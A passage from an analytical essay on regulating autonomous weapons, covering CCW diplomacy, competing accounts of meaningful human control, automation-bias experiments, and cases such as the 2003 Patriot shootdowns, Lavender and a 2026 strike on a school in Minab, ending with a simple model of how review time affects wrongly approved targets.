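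*The United States* prefers voluntary norms. In September it praised the agreed definition as flexible and clear, and asked for several more years of work, with more sessions each year and specialist subgroups. It said the experts had not settled how existing rules apply to these weapons or when a modified weapon needs a new review, and that the technology and military practice were changing quickly. It also wanted states to share information about their practice voluntarily, to build confidence and inform the text.

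This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Experts may need years to agree on how to test software that learns, but a limit on flight time doesn't depend on what kind of software the weapon contains. Boulanin and colleagues claimed this advantage for such measures in 2020.

*China* welcomed the experts' report, supported further development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It was not among the five countries that voted against negotiations in October. Its 2022 working paper had proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing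 that an army would want. For example, it would not cover a Harpy that its operator can recall, however large its search area.

The seven states behind the protocol want one binding set of rules. Austria told the September meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes. Panama questioned the value of repeating ten years of discussion, and suggested cutting the meetings to at most five days if states would not negotiate. Many other governments share their view that the people who drafted existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

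The ICRC regretted the outcome and still wants a binding instrument. It had been willing to start from the September elements even though they lacked the two main additions it wanted, a ban on targeting people and a restriction to objectives that are military by nature. Its June advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, argues that these weapons are already in use and spreading, and that their users probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike.

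Stop Killer Robots took a harder line. Before the conference, it called for a one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Afterwards, it criticised the decision for delaying prohibitions on weapons that target people. Its concern is reasonable, since armies are buying and adapting such systems now, and rules become harder to accept once a force depends on the weapons they restrict.

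Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must pursue them outside the CCW. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a precedent. After the CCW's rules on mines disappointed many states, a group of them negotiated the treaty elsewhere, without a veto. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew in 2025 and 2026. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind most countries and put pressure on the others, but it might leave out the armies most likely to use such weapons. South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against moving the work to other forums, although South Africa wanted the CCW to negotiate.

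### Declarations without legal force

Governments have also made non-binding commitments. In 2019, the CCW experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on responsible military use of AI, where the United States launched a political declaration that more than 50 states have since endorsed. Under the declaration, states should review weapons for legality, test them for their intended uses, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

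The same month, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica issued a political declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, as the ICRC noted later that year.

Voluntary declarations can spread good practice quickly and attract governments that would refuse a treaty. They are weakest when following a limit would make fighting harder. A commander who has promised only to act responsibly can enlarge the search area during a difficult battle without breaking any specific commitment.

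The United States and China have made two narrower statements. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this agreement appears in no written statement from their talks.

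If the two leaders did agree to this, the new understanding covers far more decisions than the one on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves every target, or one who sets a search area in the morning and receives a report in the evening. Either promise would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile launchers but cannot tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply accepted it.

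## What counts as human control

An officer who accepts a computer's recommendation without considering it is involved in the decision, but hardly controls it. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what is missing, and wanted the law to require such control over every individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute part of the phrase's success to its vagueness. Governments that disagreed about what makes a weapon autonomous could still agree that people should control it, because nobody had specified how much control that meant.

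Most definitions of human control aim to exclude what Bode (2026), a professor of international relations, calls "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Bode (2025) warned in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the human in the loop may be merely "ornamental". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely, especially under stress.

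### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help an injured person in the street, yet stay indoors because fear determines what they do, whatever the reasons are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people who use it as one decision-making process, and adapt the theory's two conditions to it.

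*Tracking* requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose the relevant fact is whether children are present at a target:

- if children were present, the system would register them;
- if no children were present, it would not register any.

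The system must also act on the result as the relevant people would want, for instance by holding fire. A good record so far does not prove that it will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that has hit only tanks may similarly be responding to something that happened to accompany the tanks.

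The relevant reasons may be those of commanders, designers or lawmakers rather than the operator, so a weapon that rejected an order to shoot prisoners could still be under meaningful human control. A weapon under such control could also be used for a wicked purpose, because acceptable use requires more than control.

*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. That person need not be in control at the time. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering, but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Pilots have a similar duty to check, or have someone check, whether an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the systems later prevent them from doing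 it, pilots who skipped the check are responsible for that omission, but if they checked properly, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

The tracing condition would rule out weapons that create the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. But by itself it guarantees only that someone is answerable for a weapon, even if the weapon responds to the wrong things. Tracking is harder to apply because it comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let people set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, and accept that people may disagree about whose reasons matter. Four years later, Veluwenkamp (2022) was still resolving an ambiguity in the idea in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, to help designers apply it.

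### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three roles for the human. The human must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, must be answerable in a criminal court if the weapon breaks the law, and, as a moral agent, must make the decisions that affect people's lives and property. A human safeguard is still needed even if machines outperform soldiers on average, because machines and soldiers make different mistakes. In tests, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches, an error any soldier would catch.

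No single arrangement secures all this for every weapon. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this puts no restraint on the weapon after launch and leaves the state unable to protect civilians who arrive later. A ban on all autonomy, on the other hand, would take away missile defences that hardly anyone opposes. They therefore adapt a scale from Sharkey:

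1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions in the form of if–then rules based on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. Level 4 may be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects, if its surroundings are sufficiently orderly. Level 3 may be enough for a planned attack on a target that people have already chosen, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people in deserts or on the high seas, if no civilians are there, because someone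 can still check for people who are wounded or surrendering. Software that learns and weapons that loiter or swarm need levels 1 and 2.

Level 5 is ruled out, except that preset limits can be enough if they confine the weapon so tightly that a person has in effect chosen the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the boundary with two uses of guided missiles. In the first, an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. This counts as level 1 because the operator has chosen the tanks. In the second, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this use borderline but would not exempt it, because the operator has not chosen the targets. An early Brimstone that worked only in this way did not meet the rules of engagement for the war in Afghanistan,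 so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The strict default is the main difference from the ICRC's proposal, which prohibits two classes of weapon and regulates the rest. An unforeseen weapon would fall under levels 1 and 2 until states agreed otherwise, which is an advantage in theory. But the default would bind only states that accepted it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that some major military powers, including the United States, have resisted such a binding requirement.

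### "Control" and "judgment"

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote from its 2012 policy. The policy requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment.

Judgment is a mental act and control is power over events, so a person can have one without the other. An intelligence officer who studies a target for a week and concludes that it is lawful has exercised judgment but may have no means of stopping the missile. A guard who can cut the power to an automatic gun has some control but may have no idea what the gun is shooting at. Judgment can also be finished before launch, whereas control, in the ordinary sense, lasts as long as the thing being controlled is acting. The American phrase therefore fits a weapon that nobody can recall,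 but it is doubtful whether such a weapon is under human "control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a United Nations researcher who favours "control" partly because "judgment" is the more passive word.

"Appropriate" lets the amount of human control vary and sets no minimum. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact, but it implies that some amounts are too small to count. Amoroso and Tamburrini show that a minimum is compatible with variation, since under their scheme the level of control changes with the weapon while the three human roles stay fixed. They differ from Washington largely over who decides how much control is enough. The American wording lets each government decide for itself, while their scheme requires a government to get the agreement of other states before it can go below level 2.

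The two phrases also apply to different things. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, whereas "the use of force" could mean a single decision to launch a weapon that then makes several attacks. The American sentence concerns the weapon's design, which must allow an operator to exercise judgment. An operator's failure to do so does not make the design defective.

The American choice of "judgment" over "control" has some merit. The crew of an automatic ship gun exercise judgment when they switch it on and set its limits, but they don't control each shot. The experts' draft at the CCW combines the two words in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bode reads the measures attached to this phrase in the 2026 text as an attempt to keep human control from becoming nominal. The "and" suggests that states must ensure both, but "context-appropriate" would let a government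 argue that its context required very little of either.

### Consent given in advance

When a machine acts too fast for a person to deliberate, one remedy is for the person to decide in advance. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up habitual reactions but not careful deliberation. Devitt adds that slow machines are a problem too, because nobody can concentrate for weeks on an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing. The paper's proposal is an "advance control directive", in which a commander decides beforehand what a machine may do while no one can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s to let patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later became unable to decide.

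Before a mission, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow a fast system down until people could follow each decision, and speed a slow one up until it held their attention. The commander would then sign a document that sets out, among other things:

- what the machine can do, and in what terrain and weather;
- the missions and settings that the commander authorises;
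- the commander's goals and the risks the commander accepts;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does.

In the field, the machine would compare what it detects with the scenarios in the directive, act only as authorised, and keep a record for the commander. The planning also has to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that finds a stranded ship should help, even though helping would reveal the vessel's own position.

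A commander's signature alone would not establish human control. Medical directives carry more legal weight when the patient has had sustained conversations with expert staff, and misleading information can undermine their validity. By the same reasoning, if staff tell a commander only some of the facts, the commander has not really agreed to what the machine will do.

The obvious objection is that the commander consents before knowing the facts. Devitt takes this objection seriously and reports extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to affect important outcomes. Illness changes too quickly, and no conversation covers every combination of disease and treatment. War is likely to be worse, because an enemy will try to create situations nobody planned for. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited. The commander only has to find some functions that people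 can plan for, not foresee the whole battle, and the machine will not revise the agreement.

This reply works for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples. It is weaker for a weapon that searches a town, where civilians may arrive after the commander has signed the directive. The directive could require the weapon to stop whenever conditions no longer match the plan, but the weapon would then have to detect the change. Devitt's example of misplaced confidence is a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs as a truck with 95% confidence.

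The medical comparison also overlooks two differences. A doctor or relative can interpret a care directive that does not fit the situation, but nobody can do this for a weapon out of contact. Patients also decide about their own lives, while commanders decide about other people's. Devitt answers that commanders still risk legal liability and lasting distress over harm they have caused. Those risks may make commanders careful, but the people the weapon may harm have not consented. Devitt's central claim is conditional and easier to accept: if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should state the justification and let others examine it.

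### From principle to daily practice

A commander may sign a careful directive and still have to work with a confusing screen and too little time. A University of Southern Denmark research project led by Bode has tried to work out how armed forces should address such problems. It published an interim map of practices, Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, followed by a final toolkit, The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The toolkit recommends 54 sets of practices drawn from 49 people with military, legal, technical and other expertise. The project notes that many of these practices are already used for other military systems, but it did not measure how often forces follow them.

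The project prefers the term "agency" to "control". Bode argues that "control" suggests a person directing a machine from above, when in practice the machine also shapes what the person notices and chooses. The toolkit defines agency as the capacity to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. An operator who sees several courses of action can deliberate better than one whose screen nudges them towards a single strike, even if both are free to refuse.

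Contributors recommend that operators check the machine's output against other intelligence. Forces can also have more than one operator review a targeting decision, slow the pace of an operation (one contributor calls this "tactical patience"), and keep the means to override or switch off the system. They should log the targeting process and record malfunctions, as airliners do with black boxes. Nadibaidze warns against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval", and would limit the speed of decisions except where a threat such as an incoming missile leaves no choice.

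The AutoPractices Project particularly stresses early choices. Commanders may think they have more agency than they do, because designers have already decided what the system will show them and how anyone can intervene. But checking, reviewing and waiting use up the time and staff that armies often buy these systems to save. The toolkit acknowledges that organisations that prize speed may neglect such practices, and that adopting them depends on resources.

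### Three cases

Definitions that sound alike can differ when applied to cases, as three hypothetical ones show. In the first, an officer approves sixty strikes in an hour without reading any of the files. In the second, a survey finds no civilians in a two-kilometre square, and a commander sends a weapon to attack tanks there for twenty minutes, but jamming cuts the link after five minutes. In the third, a supervisor can stop a weapon at any time, but it fires two seconds after it displays each target. The verdicts below are inferences from each account.

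| Account | Strikes approved unread | Tight limits, then no contact | Stop button, no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, unless the software itself tracks the relevant reasons | Yes, if the weapon responds to changes that matter and the commander understood it | The button adds nothing; control depends on designers and commanders |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, level 3 in name only | Usually no | No, except in defence against objects |
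| American wording | The design may comply | Probably yes | Yes, if officials find the level "appropriate" |
| Devitt | No, the consent is uninformed | Yes, under a well-informed directive | Yes, if a directive covers the attacks |
| The AutoPractices Project | No, if the officer lacked time or information | Partly: the commander could act before launch but not after | No, though urgent defence may justify the speed |

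**Unread approvals.** An officer who approves sixty strikes an hour without reading the files has one minute for each. If a minute is too short to read a file, the officer's control is nominal in Bode's sense, and responsibility lies with whoever set the pace. If a minute is enough and the officer is careless, the officer still meets the American sentence and the AutoPractices definition, which both concern what a person is able to do, but fails Amoroso and Tamburrini's test, which requires someone to actually catch the machine's errors. Their test is better for the people on the ground, who are equally unprotected whether the officer is overworked or lazy. Capacity is easier to inspect, however, because an auditor can measure the time available for each decision but not the attention the officer gave it.

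**Lost contact.** The accounts disagree most about this case. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, much depends on what the commander knew. An order to destroy six tanks that the survey had found would resemble the salvo, while an order to destroy any tank in the square would resemble Brimstone's kill box. Devitt could accept either order if the planning was good enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the weapon would hold fire if a tank's crew climbed out with their hands up. If it would not, it does not track the reason to spare them, even if the twenty minutes pass without incident. The small square and short flight only make that failure less likely to matter. The AutoPractices work could count for or against human control here. Its interim map calls for a continuous connection between weapon and operator, while its final toolkit puts more emphasis on boundaries that people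 set early.

Few people would say that a supervisor with two seconds to press a stop button has meaningful control over the first shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that humans supervising attacks at superhuman speed have only the illusion of control. Yet they accept level 4 for missile defence, where supervisors have the least time. The supervisor there can stop a run of wrong shots, but the exception must be tolerable mainly because the target is a missile with nobody aboard. If the same weapon fired at vehicles with people in them, the button would be just as useful, but the first wrong shot could kill someone. Devitt would look for the human decision in the planning, which makes the supervisor's case much like the commander's. Experiments can help establish how many seconds a supervisor needs, but they cannot settle whether a decision made last week counts as control over a shot fired today.

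## How well human supervisors catch machine errors

A person who approves a machine's targets, or who can stop its attacks, protects civilians only by noticing mistakes and acting on them. Supervisors fail to do this for several reasons. They may have too little time to examine the evidence, or the file may omit a crucial fact. They may have too many cases to give each one enough attention. Automation bias may lead them to accept an answer that the evidence in front of them contradicts. Some have doubts but approve anyway because their superiors want results. These problems need different remedies, since training against automation bias will not help an officer whose map is out of date.

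### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small American samples, and few involved military tasks. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with either seven or ten seconds for each.

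In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results roughly fit this prediction. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI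 advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

These percentages count all switches made on advice, whether they corrected a mistake or created one. The fall to 16% could therefore mean that knowledgeable people resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

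In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of all AI-advised trials, compared with 9.0% for the public sample. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. These figures still understate the effect of bad advice, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

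The result is encouraging for armies, but the reason for it is unclear. Cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, while the public sample got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The public sample took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and no lives depended on their answers.

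The experiment also tests only one kind of automation bias, in which a person follows bad advice. It does not test errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gives no warning.

### Trusting the machine too little

Supervisors can also reject correct advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1%. Both groups did this far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

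These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted that answer. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it must include many in which a cadet gave the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it. Counting those trials as rejections makes the cadets look much more stubborn than they were.

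Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*'s shooting down of the Iranian airliner as a real case of too little trust in a machine. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Fleischman's account of the reused tracking label, however, implies that the ships' equipment also gave the crew misleading information, so a crew that trusted its equipment more might still have made the mistake.

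Improving the machine does not make the supervisor more alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. For example, if a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, 4% of cases end wrongly. If a better machine is wrong in only 2% of cases, but its supervisor has grown used to agreeing with it and catches 20% of the errors, 1.6% end wrongly. Civilians are safer with the second machine, although its supervisor corrects errors in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 6% for the first.

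### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Human failures also contributed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

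That last point makes it hard to blame the crews' psychology alone. A crew member who accepts the machine's classification because the organisation expects it is following procedure. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If staff trust a program more than its accuracy warrants because the army's procedures require it, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote those procedures.

The crews also had a sensible reason not to hesitate, since a delay could have killed them if the object on the screen had been a missile aimed at the battery. A supervisor in that position will tend to fire when in doubt, and more training in scepticism may not change this much. Better identification equipment, or a rule that keeps friendly aircraft out of the battery's area, would reduce how often crews face that choice.

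### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify every target independently.

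Based on a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders chose to require before an attack.

If the officers were right, the reviews were too short to catch most errors, and slower reviews would have saved lives. If Kahn and colleagues are right, reviewers may have done what their commanders wanted by approving names that met a low standard of certainty. An extra hour would then have changed little unless commanders also raised the standard. The army's records of review times and mistakes could show which account is right, but they are not public.

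### The 2026 Iran war and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports to help staff find and prepare targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Kahn and colleagues note that before the Iran war, an army unit of 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller staff leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

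On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. By March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its full findings by late November.

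The accounts agree most closely about the intelligence, which was outdated. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American database still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report based on officials familiar with the inquiry. According to that report, some analysts had noticed that the school had a playground and that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the base, but nobody entered this in the main database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the system holding an analyst's note was not connected to the one holding the target list.

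An officer who studied only the official file would have concluded that the target was a military site, however long the review lasted. More time would have helped if the officer had used it to check other sources. An internet search could have revealed the school, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

**Time and missing warnings.** The fullest summary of Bloomberg's findings is in a partisan newsletter, Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Its headline overstates the findings, which list several causes. Staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. If this is accurate, they treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound,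 which is a kind of omission error that the aircraft experiments could not test.

Three of CNN's sources said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. That would be a case of pressure to approve. Both accounts could be true if the platform warned that the intelligence was old but did not detect that it was wrong. Better software might fix a missing alert, but it is up to commanders to address ignored alerts, and they have to be willing to accept delay.

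AI's role in the Minab strike is still disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources also blamed people, and its article notes that the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, whereas a school is a fixed site. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

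Some reports also mention Claude, Anthropic's language model, which worked with Maven during the campaign. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither claim shows that Claude had anything to do with the school.

An outdated database would have misled human planners too, so the error could have happened without AI. AI most plausibly contributed by speeding up the work. Without software such as Maven, the staff could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly, and a shorter list would have left more time for each one. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but this offers little reassurance, because having a human decide did not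 prevent the strike.

**Civilian-harm staff as a second check.** *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command ran the campaign, and its civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Erfan adds that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. The full team could not have examined every target on the day, since ten people sharing 1,000 targets over ten hours would have had six minutes for each. The team would have been more useful in the preceding months, when it could have listed schools and hospitals near military bases.

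At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because the technology leaves people less time to intervene. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics' concerns extend beyond weapons that attack by themselves. The Minab disaster supports their warning, but a single case cannot establish how often reviewers miss errors. Measuring that would require counting the wrong targets among the 13,000, including the ones that reviewers caught.

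*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, but the rise alone does not prove that AI caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### How many wrong targets get through

A simple calculation shows how the pace of a campaign affects its errors. Let *N* be the number of targets a system proposes in a day, *w* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. Then

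wrong targets approved = N × w × (1 − c).

If 5% of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers who caught 80% of the 50 errors would approve 10 wrong targets. One thousand is close to the number of targets struck on the first day in Iran.

The 5% and the other inputs below are invented. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, and below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Setting *w* at 40% would be a mistake, because misreading an object in an image is not the same as putting a wrong target on a strike list.

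Review time can be added to the calculation. Suppose the file contains enough information to reveal 80% of the errors, and that a reviewer needs ten minutes on average to spot one of these, with the same chance in every minute. After *t* minutes the share caught is

c = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/10)).

| Review time per target | Staff hours for 1,000 targets | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
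| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 76% | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 51% | 25 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 15% | 43 |
| 30 seconds | 8 | 4% | 48 |

Cutting the review from an hour to half an hour saves 500 staff hours and lets through two more errors, while cutting it from ten minutes to two saves 134 hours and lets through 18 more. A commander who sees no harm from the first cut might wrongly expect the second to be equally harmless.

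With a fixed staff, a faster pace leads reviewers to approve more wrong targets, because they receive more of them and have less time to examine each proposal. If reviewers have 167 hours in total and the system proposes 500 targets, they can spend 20 minutes on each and will approve about 8 wrong ones. If it proposes 1,000, they can spend only 10 minutes on each and will approve about 25, more than three times as many.

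Automation bias increases wrong approvals in this model, but less than a severe shortage of time does. Suppose reviewers who spot an error still defer to the machine as often as wrong advice swayed people in the aircraft task. With 30-minute reviews, the number of wrong approvals would rise from 12 to 15 at the cadets' rate and to 19 at the public's rate. Without any bias, cutting reviews to two minutes would raise the number from 12 to 43.

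Reviewers miss ten of the 50 errors no matter how long the review lasts, because nothing in the file reveals them. Minab appears to have been an error of this kind, and catching it required another source of information.

The calculation leaves out the targets that reviewers wrongly reject. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every error but make the system useless, so an army that tests its reviewers needs to record both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

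### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that training helps people catch machine errors, but none of the experiments covered here tested this directly. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than other young people did, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the reason. A direct test would randomly assign some soldiers to a course and compare their errors with those of soldiers who had not taken it. It should include experienced officers working under pressure, since cadets do not yet approve strikes.

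In one experiment, researchers gave cadets a description of how thoroughly their machine adviser had been tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the testing had been extensive. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are honest, but in the experiment they had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from them. An army that exaggerates its testing could lead careful officers into more errors.

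Better displays also have some experimental support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on people working with AI, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Requiring a reviewer to open a recent image before approving a target would fit these findings, but merely adding a paragraph on why the program chose the target might increase misplaced trust.

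The aircraft experiments did not isolate the effect of a slower pace. In the nine-country study, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is less time than participants had to compare an aircraft with a guide, and far too little to discover that a building had become a school.

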